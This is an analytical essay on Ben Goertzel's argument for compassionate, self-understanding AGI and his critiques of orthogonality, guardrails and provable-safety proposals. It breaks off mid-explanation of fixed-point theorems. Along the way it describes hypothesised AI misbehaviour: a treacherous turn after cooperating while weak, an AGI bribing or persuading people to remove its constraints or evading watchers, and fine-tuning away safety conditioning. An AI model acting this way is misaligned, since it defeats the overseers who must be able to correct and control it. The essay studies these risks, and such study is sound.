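# Ben Goertzel's Case for Compassionate, Self-Reflective AGI

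## What Goertzel proposes and what he argues against

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician and AI researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that has roughly human breadth of ability and can learn and act in situations nobody prepared it for. He helped found AGI as a research field. He holds an unusual position on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or people in general, would want it to pursue. People worry most about aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, because one with the wrong goals could end the human race and people might be unable to stop it.

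Goertzel accepts that this could happen. He proposes building systems with two qualities, compassion and self-understanding. He uses "compassion" mainly to mean a top-level goal of benefiting people and other sentient beings, though he sometimes uses it to mean felt empathy as well. Self-understanding is a system's ability to model itself well enough to predict the effects of a change to itself. He wants to build these systems on his own software framework, OpenCog Hyperon, and run them on a network with no single owner. He thinks they are more likely to turn out well than systems that depend on fixed constraints.

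### Goertzel and Yudkowsky

Goertzel's CV (2021) lists a 1989 doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and sixteen authored books. It also lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET, a blockchain-based network for running AI on many machines, and as chair of both the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial General Intelligence Society. The writer Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, credits him with coining "artificial general intelligence" in about 2004. Goertzel and his co-editor then used the term in an edited volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*, to name a body of work that they wrote had no name. They distinguished this work from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

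Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote one of the edited volume's twelve chapters. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and is the best-known advocate of the view that AGI will kill everyone if people build it. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his October 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel says he has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s and dates the edited volume to 2005. He recalls that in 2000 Yudkowsky came to the New York office of Goertzel's company Webmind to persuade the staff to stop working on AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel regards this as a contradiction that has run through Yudkowsky's career, but the two aims need not conflict, since someone who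 believes that only a very careful design is safe has reason both to discourage everyone else and to try to build AGI first.

Goertzel was for a time the institute's head of research. In the 2025 reply he dates this to the early 2000s, but he gave a different account in a 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. There he wrote that he became Director of Research while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, which it and his company Novamente had started in 2008, and that OpenCog was the only institute research he directed. The 2010 account is more specific and was written closer to the events, so it is probably right, which would mean that he never ran the safety research he disagreed with.

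### From the "Scary Idea" to the 2025 reply

That 2010 post, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", set the lasting terms of the dispute. Goertzel wrote it after commenters on his blog told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was much the same as killing everybody. He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design for provably non-dangerous AGI, is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He did not dispute that AGI might do this, but he objected to the conclusion that it very probably would.

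He could find no clear written argument for that step, so he pieced one together from four claims:

- A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for them.
- Past a certain level an AGI may well improve itself so fast that nobody can intervene (a "hard takeoff").
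- A hard takeoff from anything but a provably friendly design will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the first claim reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced. He doubted the others. Human values have shifted throughout history and seemed to him fairly robust, and he expected the path to a hard takeoff to be gradual. He said he had no strong sense of how likely different outcomes would be after a hard takeoff from a design that looked friendly but came without a proof, which leaves the fourth claim open.

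He objected more firmly to the demand for proof. A proof about an idealized computer carries over to a physical one only if current physics is right, and physicists keep revising their theories. Nobody knows how to define "safe" or "friendly" as a goal precise enough to use in a proof. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be fundamentally unpredictable. He proposed experimenting instead. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, study their ethics along with their thinking, and work toward a theory. Humanity would then decide what to do next, and he listed a pause as one option.

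Two years later Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, asked Goertzel whether he still stood by the post, and Goertzel said he did. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), both wished that somebody had written out a formal defence of the institute's main positions, but they still disagreed about whether those positions were true.

Goertzel published the constructive half of his case at about the same time. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) assumed that no method could guarantee a Friendly AGI (Yudkowsky's term for one that acts with human benefit in mind) and asked what might make one more likely. Several of their nine recommendations concern upbringing. They argued that an AGI should be able to take in ethical knowledge in many forms, including remembered episodes, habits and explicit reasoning.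 Its teachers should also respect its stage of development, so that it learns about sharing with its peers before anyone teaches it about the abstract nature of justice.

But Goertzel and Pitt thought an AGI's goals should be less like ours. People drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about what their goals are. Goertzel and Pitt preferred a few explicit and relatively stable top goals. The system would derive subgoals from these top goals, which would govern much but not all of its activity. They also wanted self-improvement to go slowly at first, with people closely involved.

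The other recommendations concern the society around the AGI. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI tightly connected to what they call the Global Brain, the combined system of people, computers and the internet. Yudkowsky had suggested that a specialized program might work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt thought people should work this out themselves, through long, structured discussion with those they disagree with, and that the result should supply the AGI's goals. They also recommended creating a community of AGIs whose members could correct one that went wrong, and developing ethical theory alongside the software. Their ninth recommendation was to start soon, because the same ideas produce slower progress on today's computers than on future ones, which gives ethical theory more time to keep up.

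Some of these proposals are forms of control, so in 2012 Goertzel was not rejecting constraints as such. A community of AGIs that polices its own members monitors each of them from outside, though Goertzel and Pitt conceded that it would not protect against a member whose intelligence increased fast enough. They also discussed an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to surveil and police the human world and no inclination to modify itself, which would hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better. They saw serious practical obstacles and risks in the idea but no reason in principle why it could not succeed.

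By 2023 Goertzel had turned the ninth recommendation into a public appeal. On 25 November of that year he published "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto" in his online newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, asking readers to join him in working to bring about beneficial general intelligence "sooner rather than later". In May 2024 he responded there to *Toward Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by the researcher known as Davidad and many co-authors. In his headline he called provably safe AGI a potentially very dangerous concept, a stronger criticism than in 2010, when he had called it infeasible.

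As Goertzel himself remarks, the October 2025 reply keeps the core of his 2010 post, which is that AGI could kill everyone, that nobody has shown it probably will, and that the sensible course is to build it openly and raise it well. But he is more confident on some points. In 2010 he thought that broad intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings, though he was no surer of this than of its opposite. In 2025 he writes that intelligence and values go together in practice. He now grants that a random mind would probably not care about people, but answers that nobody is going to build one at random, because developers will start their "mind children" off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He had left a pause open as an option in 2010 and now calls it "next to impossible". He also gives ownership much more weight. In 2012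 he and Pitt favoured open development on intuition and said that neither open nor closed work was a panacea, but he now calls decentralized development technically safer.

Goertzel unfairly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. As a reader pointed out beneath the post, the book's thesis covers only superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Goertzel doesn't share the book's fears about those methods, but he isn't proposing to rely on them either, and he denies that scaling up large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, will produce AGI. The book's thesis therefore bears less directly on his project than his reply suggests.

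Goertzel has not softened his view of Yudkowsky's thesis since. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, a post from September, Goertzel (2026) calls it "extremely incorrect". The post is mainly an attack on Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had just urged the leading laboratories to slow down. But Goertzel agrees with much of what Amodei and other practitioners say, including that the risks are real and that developers are not being careful enough.

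### Constraint-based alignment

Goertzel argues against an approach that has no agreed name but can be called "constraint-based alignment". It tries to get safety from fixed rules, guardrails, components that the system cannot change, outside monitors, or proofs of safe behaviour. These methods are supposed to work whatever goals the system develops. They are worth having because nobody can yet reliably confirm that a trained system has good values, whereas engineers can at least test a monitor or a ban on certain outputs. Either may also still protect people if an attempt to instil good values partly fails.

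The label only partly fits Yudkowsky, because the Friendly AI he proposed was also meant to care about human benefit, and he wanted a proof that it would. He and Goertzel agree that an AGI should have good values, but they disagree about how much assurance people need before they build one.

The leading laboratories do not fit the label neatly either, because they also try to train good character into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models and describes its own role in training as crucial. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document to produce training data and to rank the model's responses. The new version relies more on reasoning from principles and less on rigid rules, but it keeps some hard constraints, including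 a ban on helping with biological weapons. Goertzel's 2025 contrast between Hyperon and architectures that only pursue narrow rewards, such as predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), leaves out this mixture of upbringing and guardrails.

*Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, also mixes approaches, combining decentralized governance with safety protocols and oversight. So the disagreement is largely about what to rely on most. Goertzel thinks that LLMs lack the cognitive architecture for human-level AGI, that a different design would be more capable of deliberately doing good, and that no single company should be in charge of guiding its development.

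### The argument in five premises

Goertzel makes his case across many essays and does not number its steps. The wording and order of the reconstruction below are not his.

1. **Fixed constraints will not hold a self-modifying AGI.** A system that can rewrite its own workings can eventually change or get around whatever its makers meant to be permanent.
2. **Intelligence and values are linked in practice.** Goertzel grants in theory the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He denies that it describes the minds people will actually build, whose design and upbringing will shape what they care about. He thinks of such minds as open-ended intelligences, self-organizing systems that seek both to survive and to outgrow themselves.
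3. **A compassionate system that understands itself will tend to keep its goals as it changes.** It can foresee which changes to itself would damage its concern for others, and avoid them.
4. **Hyperon is a suitable way to build one.** The framework combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning around a shared symbolic memory, and Goertzel's team is designing it for self-understanding, reflection and moral agency.
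5. **Decentralized ownership improves the odds.** In TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, a 2024 interview, Goertzel said that a single controlling party would bend an AGI's mind toward its own narrow interests. He would rather see AGI develop as the internet and the Linux operating system did.

*Conclusion: good outcomes become more likely, though not certain, if people build and raise AGI in this way.*

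Premises 1 and 3 both concern a system changing itself, and Goertzel's argument works only if an AGI can shed a rule this way more easily than it can shed its compassion. Premises 4 and 5 are easier to reject separately, since someone could accept the first three and still prefer another architecture or another kind of owner.

Goertzel's conclusion is also a comparison. In the 2025 reply, he writes that his approach "won't guarantee good outcomes — nothing can do that", and claims only that it is far more likely to succeed than trying to halt development or pressing on without regard to architecture, ownership and early uses. He is similarly guarded about whether compassion would arise by itself. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he says that a superintelligence "could well" converge on compassionate values even from a nasty start. He doesn't put a figure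 on how much his approach would improve the odds, and he and Pitt wrote in 2012 that the size of the effect seemed impossible to estimate.

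## Does greater intelligence bring compassion?

Goertzel's second premise links intelligence to values, and compassion is the value that matters most to his case. He usually uses the word to mean a top-level goal of benefiting others. This differs from felt empathy, because a mind might hold the goal without feeling much. Some of his evidence concerns only helpful behaviour, which requires neither the goal nor the empathy. For example, a swindler may help people only to get their money.

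Goertzel's evidence from animals concerns empathy and warmth, while his evidence from language models concerns their behaviour. But he proposes to build in a top-level goal, and his third premise, that a compassionate AGI will tend to stay compassionate as it changes, is also about that goal. People need a superintelligence to keep behaving helpfully after they have lost the power to correct it. The evidence from animals and language models therefore supports his case only if there is some reason to expect a system that shows warmth or politeness to have the goal as well.

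### The orthogonality thesis

The standard argument against any link between intelligence and compassion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. That skill is useful for any project, so a highly intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

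Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he rejects the exception many people think of first, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. He argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate every fully rational being who grasps them, a system might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan very well.

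Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. He notes that it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, and he thinks we might predict a system's goals from what its designers intended or from a human brain they copied. But he writes that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a claim about what people are likely to build, so Goertzel has to answer it.

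Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review that shares its main title with Bostrom's 2014 book, makes fun of the words "in principle". He writes that thermodynamics in principle allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. He also doubts that there is one sensible way to rank minds by intelligence, and suspects that some kinds of intelligence suit some kinds of goals. The chicken comparison is poor because physicists know from theory how wildly improbable the chicken is, while nobody has such a theory for a brilliant mind with bad goals. Goertzel himself stresses that ignorance when he criticizes Bostrom for being too sure of disaster.

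Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the transcript of their 2026 debate, separates three claims that people often run together:

- A mind could be extremely intelligent and have terrible values. Goertzel said this is probably true.
- A large share of possible minds are like that. Goertzel said he was less sure. In 2015 he had found it hard to dispute that human-friendly minds are a small fraction of the physically possible ones.
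- We are likely to build one. Goertzel said this is the claim that we should actually care about.

He nonetheless called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". That is unfair to Bostrom, who stated explicitly in his 2012 paper that the thesis concerns possibility. The complaint is fairer against people who go from "possible" to "probable" without further argument. Goertzel also objects, more substantially, that a mind's goals are interwoven with the rest of it and can't be added afterwards. In 2015 he quoted Weinbaum, whose theory of open-ended intelligence he favours, as saying that competence and goals develop together. They may both be right, but a ruthless mind's goals could be just as interwoven with its intelligence as a kind one's.

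### Open-ended intelligence

In his review, Goertzel attributes the problem to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view of intelligence. He says they think of an intelligent system as something that maximizes a reward, and then worry about what happens when the reward is for something foolish. Weinbaum and his colleague Viktoras Veitas instead describe intelligence as a process in which many different interacting agents become better coordinated and form new, larger individuals. Brains, beehives, slime molds and human societies all develop this way. No goal fixed in advance directs the process, and such a system revises its goals as it tries to survive and outgrow itself. Goertzel compares it to a child, who gets better at reaching its goals as it grows up but also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*,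 he said an AGI's values could be more coherent than ours but would keep evolving, ideally with some give and take between the two.

If advanced minds are like this, a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, the usual example in these arguments, looks unlikely, because it would have to keep one trivial goal through every stage of its growth. This is a fair objection to one scenario, but it doesn't show that advanced minds would be compassionate, since neither surviving nor outgrowing oneself requires concern for others' welfare. Goertzel gives natural selection as an example of an open-ended process, and he calls it "extremely cruel and wasteful" by his own ethical standards. He also writes that an open-ended intelligence may give up a long-cherished goal "seemingly all of a sudden", so it could also give up a compassionate one.

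Open-endedness does not make optimization harmless either. Shapira worried that AI systems are rapidly getting better at bringing about whatever outcomes they aim for, which is bad for anyone who wants a different outcome. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe", though he accepted that superintelligences would become extremely good at achieving goals. He said that he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this hardly sums up what he has done with his life. But the children are safe with him because he loves them, and he and Shapira were arguing about whether a superintelligence would feel anything similar about us.

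In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) models general intelligence on living things, as Goertzel does, but is more pessimistic about how AGI would behave. He argues that the abilities any useful AGI would need, including autonomy, imagination, creativity and lifelong learning, would also let it deceive, disobey and do harm. Its "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away as it learned, or it could deliberately remove them. He thinks we should expect no better behaviour from AGI than we do from well-behaved people and trained animals. That standard is tolerable for people and animals but worrying for a system that can outthink everyone.

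### Animals and language models

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel says that intelligence and values are linked in existing minds. He writes that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to have more compassion and warmth. He adds that humans' compassion is broader in scope than that of most other mammals, because their intelligence lets them empathize with creatures unlike themselves.

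Goertzel cites no studies for the claim that more intelligent animals are more compassionate. The pattern is familiar, but mammals differ from reptiles and earthworms in much besides intelligence. Mammal mothers feed their young on milk, and many species live in groups whose members depend on one another. An animal whose offspring will die without care has to respond to their distress, however intelligent it is. Separating these explanations would require comparing intelligent animals that live alone with less intelligent ones that live in close groups. If parental care and group life matter most, we couldn't expect an AI that had neither to become compassionate just by becoming more intelligent.

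The mechanism Goertzel suggests for people is more plausible. It takes intelligence to imagine the life of a very different creature, so a mind that already cares about others might extend that care further as it became more intelligent. But a torturer or a con artist also benefits from understanding what other people feel. Humans have a great capacity for empathy but farm and kill billions of other animals a year, so feeling empathy doesn't reliably lead to helping when helping would require a sacrifice.

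*Trust and Cooperation*, an essay from the University of Michigan's computer science department, offers a rival account of where human decency comes from. It presents ethics as cultural knowledge that has evolved because it encourages people to act for the good of their society, which in turn promotes their own welfare. Trust and cooperation are key to this process. If the account is right, people are decent partly because they need one another, and an AGI that needed nobody wouldn't be under the same pressure. It might still learn the culture if it grew up among people, as Goertzel hopes. But its decency would then come from its upbringing rather than its intelligence, since a less intelligent system could have had the same upbringing.

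His other evidence comes from large language models. Developers can meaningfully influence how these models behave through training, which Goertzel reasonably takes as a hint that teaching values to machines is tractable. He also offers this as evidence that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal, but it counts against that claim and fits Bostrom's thesis rather well. If developers can change a model's values by changing its training, then its intelligence doesn't determine those values, and the same methods could in principle produce an equally intelligent but cruel model.

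An AI's good behaviour also doesn't establish what its goals are. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. In 2015 Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested that researchers look for it in AIs below human level. They should, but a system too weak to get away with treachery may not reveal much about one that could. Goertzel also doesn't expect language models to become AGI, so their behaviour gives him only limited evidence of how an AGI would behave.

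### Mind children

Goertzel is most persuasive when he answers the argument about random minds with his idea of "mind children". He wrote in 2015 that the descendants of the AGIs we build won't be random either, because experience of people and the physical world will shape them as they modify themselves.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, supports part of Goertzel's argument. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. The paper replies that intelligent people with foresight direct the development of AI, which makes it more like domestication than evolution in the wild. But domestication doesn't guarantee gentleness, since people have bred guard dogs as well as lapdogs. A mind can be far from random and still be dangerous, either because its makers wanted something other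 than kindness or because they tried to make it kind and failed.

Goertzel worries a good deal about the motives of AGI's makers. He told Shapira that the people who create the first AGI may be thinking about their own wealth and power. Shapira also asked how he would feel about a laboratory with no selfish motives that kept improving a "neutral" system's benchmark scores until it was superintelligent. Goertzel said this wouldn't make him very happy, and that he would much rather put a compassionate goal system into the AGI explicitly. So he doesn't really deny that we are likely to build a dangerous mind, but he thinks we can avoid it and that the industry isn't currently doing what that would take.

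Goertzel thinks a compassionate AGI would need something like good parenting. He has five children, three of them grown up, and says it isn't that hard to raise a child to be warm and loving, though a child raised "like an attack dog" might turn on you. Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that children are born with the capability and that a loving upbringing brings it out. He said engineers would have to give an AGI the equivalent of that inborn capability, with an architecture that has motivation at its core and is equipped to understand itself and others, and with compassion among its top-level goals. His 2026 design also includes a need for "nurturing". People would then raise the system by working with it on beneficial projects as it matured.

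This admission matters more than Goertzel acknowledges. Evolution has already done the hardest part of making a child compassionate before the parents start, and no amount of love would get the same result from a crocodile. His success as a father is therefore no evidence of how hard it will be to engineer a compassionate AGI. Even a reader who largely agreed with the 2025 reply commented beneath it that we can't be completely sure a well-raised AGI won't become a psychopath, because we can't be completely sure of that with our own children. Society might also be unable to contain a bad superintelligence the way it can usually contain one bad adult.

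Goertzel also puts the point in terms of dynamical systems. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system settles toward the same end state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If there is a basin of compassionate AGIs, he says, we should start inside it and not mess around at the edge to see what happens. This is good advice if the basin is wide enough for us to start inside it and we can tell whether a given AGI is there. He has a mathematical argument that a compassionate mind with ample resources would tend to stay compassionate, but it doesn't establish how close to compassionate the first attempt has to be.

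Yudkowsky thinks an AI's values have to be very close to ours, because human values are complicated and a short description of them can go badly wrong. In Bostrom's example, an AI meant to make us smile paralyses our faces into permanent grins. Goertzel replied in 2015 that this is mainly a problem for systems whose programmers write the goal as an explicit function to maximize. Another kind of system might absorb complex values implicitly by interacting with people. This is also his best answer to Bostrom's remark that simple goals are easier to build, since nobody would have to specify human values in full. He accepts that such a system could still learn the wrong lessons.

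### Abundance and cooperation

Two of Goertzel's posts from 2023 offer more general grounds for optimism. In one of them, *Robust Cognitive Strategies for Resource-Rich Minds*, he argues that people fear superintelligence because they imagine it as short of resources, as animals have nearly always been. He recalls moving from poor city neighbourhoods to Rockville, Maryland, where he left his front door unlocked for nine years, though it took him a long time to get used to not needing the lock. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro has argued that advanced AIs will behave like systems competing for resources. Goertzel thinks this view is a habit of mind from times of scarcity, like locking the door in Rockville. He had been interested in the effects of abundance since at least December 2010, when he wondered in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* whether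 society would gradually approach an optimum as technology reduced scarcity.

The main resource Goertzel has in mind is computing power. A mind with plenty of it could retain the experiences behind its beliefs, which would make it more willing to change those beliefs. It could assign one part of itself to observe the rest. It could also keep detailed knowledge about each person it wanted to help and, with their consent, simulate them to find out what would be good for them.

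It could also check itself in two ways that people can't. It could make many copies of itself with slightly different memories or ways of thinking, ask each what to do, and favour a course that a decent number recommended. It could also keep its old versions, reactivate them occasionally, explain the current situation to them, and roll back changes they disapproved of. Goertzel strongly suspects somebody could prove that such minds would be much less likely to modify themselves in idiotic ways.

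Even if these checks work, they would protect whatever values the mind had to begin with. A ruthless mind's former selves would not object to its ruthlessness. Goertzel recognizes this. He writes that better models of other people "wouldn't help a mind without a basic orientation toward compassion", and he predicts more robust compassion only for minds that put compassion first at the outset. The argument from abundance has a problem too. Goertzel concedes that resources abundant enough for everyday human needs would still be scarce for mathematicians who want ever more powerful computers. An open-ended intelligence that is always trying to outgrow itself seems much more like those mathematicians than like people with everyday needs.

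Goertzel published the other post, "Why the Good Guys Will Usually Win", on 9 July 2023, with the subtitle "(In Real Life Too) ... a Sketch of an Argument". In the 2026 debate, he gave a reason of his own for expecting superintelligences to get along. He said cooperation is more efficient than strife because agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things from each other.

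History offers mixed support for this. *the past and future of good and evil*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, names war as the main driver of cultural evolution in the farming era, and capitalism since then. The future might be harsher still. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, discusses the worry that AIs, which can copy themselves extremely quickly, will compete with each other for bare subsistence. Even if the AIs cooperate, they might do so at our expense, as gang members do. Goertzel told Shapira that a closely connected network of superintelligences could itself be malevolent. He expects a good one only if people give its members caring values at the start.

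### If the starting values are bad

Goertzel would like to show that a superintelligence will become compassionate however it starts out, but he told Shapira that he has tried and failed to convince himself of this. He is satisfied with his argument that an AGI that is already compassionate, and has the right architecture, will probably stay that way. But he said he hasn't come up with "even a rigorous just-so story" for how one that "starts out an asshole" would become compassionate. He points out that this doesn't rule out such a system improving. Still, he is an optimist who looked for such an argument, so his failure to find one should lower anyone's hopes that intelligence alone will fix bad values.

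Without that argument, the second premise is only that an AGI's architecture, first goals and upbringing will together shape what it cares about, and that people have some control over all three. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have no reason to disagree, since the importance of starting values is a large part of why they are worried. In the debate, Shapira suggested that we should try to put care for sentient life near the centre of a superintelligence's goals, and Goertzel agreed. Shapira then said that this was a good statement of the alignment problem, and that he thought doing it was hard.

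Goertzel thinks building compassionate AGI is about as hard as other major engineering projects, like building a laptop or a bridge. He expects funding it to be harder, because companies want profit and governments want national security. But engineers can test a bridge with a heavy load before opening it to the public, and nobody yet has a comparably reliable way to test whether a mind cares about people or has only learned to act as though it does.

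## Can self-understanding keep an AGI's goals stable?

An AGI that cared about people would rewrite its own software, and perhaps its hardware, and any of those changes could weaken that care. Goertzel's third premise is that self-understanding would help the AGI prevent this. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) sketches the mathematics behind this premise. It proposes giving an AGI metagoals, which are goals about its own goals, such as changing them only slowly.

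### Why Goertzel distrusts guardrails

He begins with the usual alternatives: making part of the system unchangeable, putting guardrails in its motivational system, appointing another AI as its guardian, or having several AIs watch one another. He thinks none of these will be viable once AGI reaches the human level, for four reasons:

- The parts of a system that can change will often find ways around the parts that can't.
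- Human goals are ambiguous and keep evolving, so a precise copy of anyone's goals probably wouldn't be coherent.
- An AGI that deals with people and other AIs can ask, bribe or bargain with them to change its "unchangeable" parts.
- Extra watchers only help if they have suitable motives themselves.

He explains each reason in about a sentence and refers readers to earlier essays for the rest. His doubt about watchers is a shift from 2012, when he and Pitt recommended a community of AGIs that would correct any member that went wrong. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel adds the practical worry that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can fine-tune away its safety conditioning. But in the same essay he wants an AGI's self-modification to be auditable, so he still sees some role for outside checks.

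Some designers still rely on fixed parts. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes agents with five layers of goals, topped by an "immutable safety constitution". Lower layers can narrow the higher ones but can't override them, and an agent needs its owner's approval to change its founding mission. Goertzel's reasons justify caution about such a design, since a clever enough agent might find a way around the top layer or persuade its owner to approve a change.

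But these arguments only show that fixed constraints can fail, while Goertzel concludes that such constraints aren't viable at all. A rule against making one particular virus doesn't require a coherent copy of human values. A constraint that an AGI will eventually get around may also hold long enough for people to learn what the AGI is like.

### Proofs of safety

In his May 2024 post, Goertzel criticized the most ambitious kind of constraint, a mathematical proof that an AI is safe. He was responding to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which calls for a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model.

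The strongest reply to Goertzel comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who helped write that paper, in their earlier *Provably safe systems* (2023). They point out that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, even if finding it was very hard, so people could use a simple program they trust to check proofs from a powerful AI they don't trust. In a LessWrong discussion, *Provably Safe AI*, a defender of the proposal says people should treat AGIs as full adversaries and trust only mathematical proof and the laws of physics.

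These guardrails can be outside the AGI's mind, so that it can't rewrite them by modifying itself. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that has an AGI design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to synthesize the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. If DNA synthesizers provably couldn't make dangerous sequences, the plot would fail however thoroughly the AGI had modified itself. This is a good answer to Goertzel's point that adaptive parts work around fixed ones, but a weaker answer to his point about bribery, because the AGI could look for somebody with an old synthesizer or talk people into doing harm by some other means.

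Goertzel also thinks the scheme would be hard to carry out. Hiller (2024) reports in *Guaranteed Safe AI Systems* that Goertzel told Omohundro the hardware and software might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and would be difficult to introduce across a decentralized technology industry. Omohundro replied that AI was getting better at proving theorems, and that secure systems could be cheaper than insecure ones because they have fewer bugs.

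Omohundro has been right about the trend. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. AI systems asked to write code and prove it correct succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in the proof language Lean.

By 2026 Goertzel agreed that language models were good at this kind of work. He told Shapira that replacing the world's software with verified software would be a very good idea, though he wasn't convinced it would stop a rogue AGI from forming. He now thinks the main obstacle is the lack of any workable formal model of the human world. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that people wouldn't necessarily have to build the world model by hand. Somebody would still need to know that the model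 described people correctly.

An AI could also use proofs to control how it changes itself. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would prove to itself that its values would survive each modification. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber as saying that even with unlimited computing power, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Goertzel wants an AGI to be free to make such improvements, so he settles for making good behaviour likely.

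### How the metagoals work

Goertzel's earlier design GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture) was an outer structure that engineers could wrap around various AGI systems to let them improve radically while keeping their original goals. The metagoals, by contrast, are part of the AGI's own motivation.

In the simplest version, the AGI spends most of its time on its ordinary goals and some of it on the metagoal. Write G(t) for its goals at time t, and d for a measure of how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal is that over each period of length N, the goals should change less than they did over the period before:

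d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c is less than 1.

If c is 0.5, each change can be at most half as big as the last. (Goertzel writes < instead of ≤, but a system that had stopped changing its goals couldn't satisfy that.)

The metagoal and the measure d are both fixed here, so they look like the unchangeable parts he has just rejected. He therefore gives two more versions. In the first, the metagoal can also change, by smaller and smaller amounts. In the second, d can change too, because a smarter AGI will probably find smarter ways to compare goals. The AGI uses its old measure to judge how far the new one has moved, which should make it harder to adopt a measure that hides large changes.

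Goertzel calls this "goal stability". He also describes a looser aim, "moderated goal evolution", in which the goals never have to settle down. One form of it simply caps each change at a fixed size:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k.

Many small changes can add up to a large one. If k is 0.01, the goals can move a distance of 1 in a hundred steps. Goertzel accepts this, and writes that an AGI's goals "may evolve radically and unpredictably over time". This suits the open-ended intelligence he expects, but it means moderated evolution alone can't keep an AGI compassionate.

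Goertzel argues that an AGI with these metagoals would settle into the behaviour they describe. His argument uses two theorems about fixed points, which are states that a process leaves unchanged.

The contraction mapping theorem applies to processes that bring any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed factor. Take the rule "halve the number and add 1". If you start from 0, you get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If you start from 10, you get 6, 4, 3, also approaching 2. The theorem guarantees that every such process has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting point.

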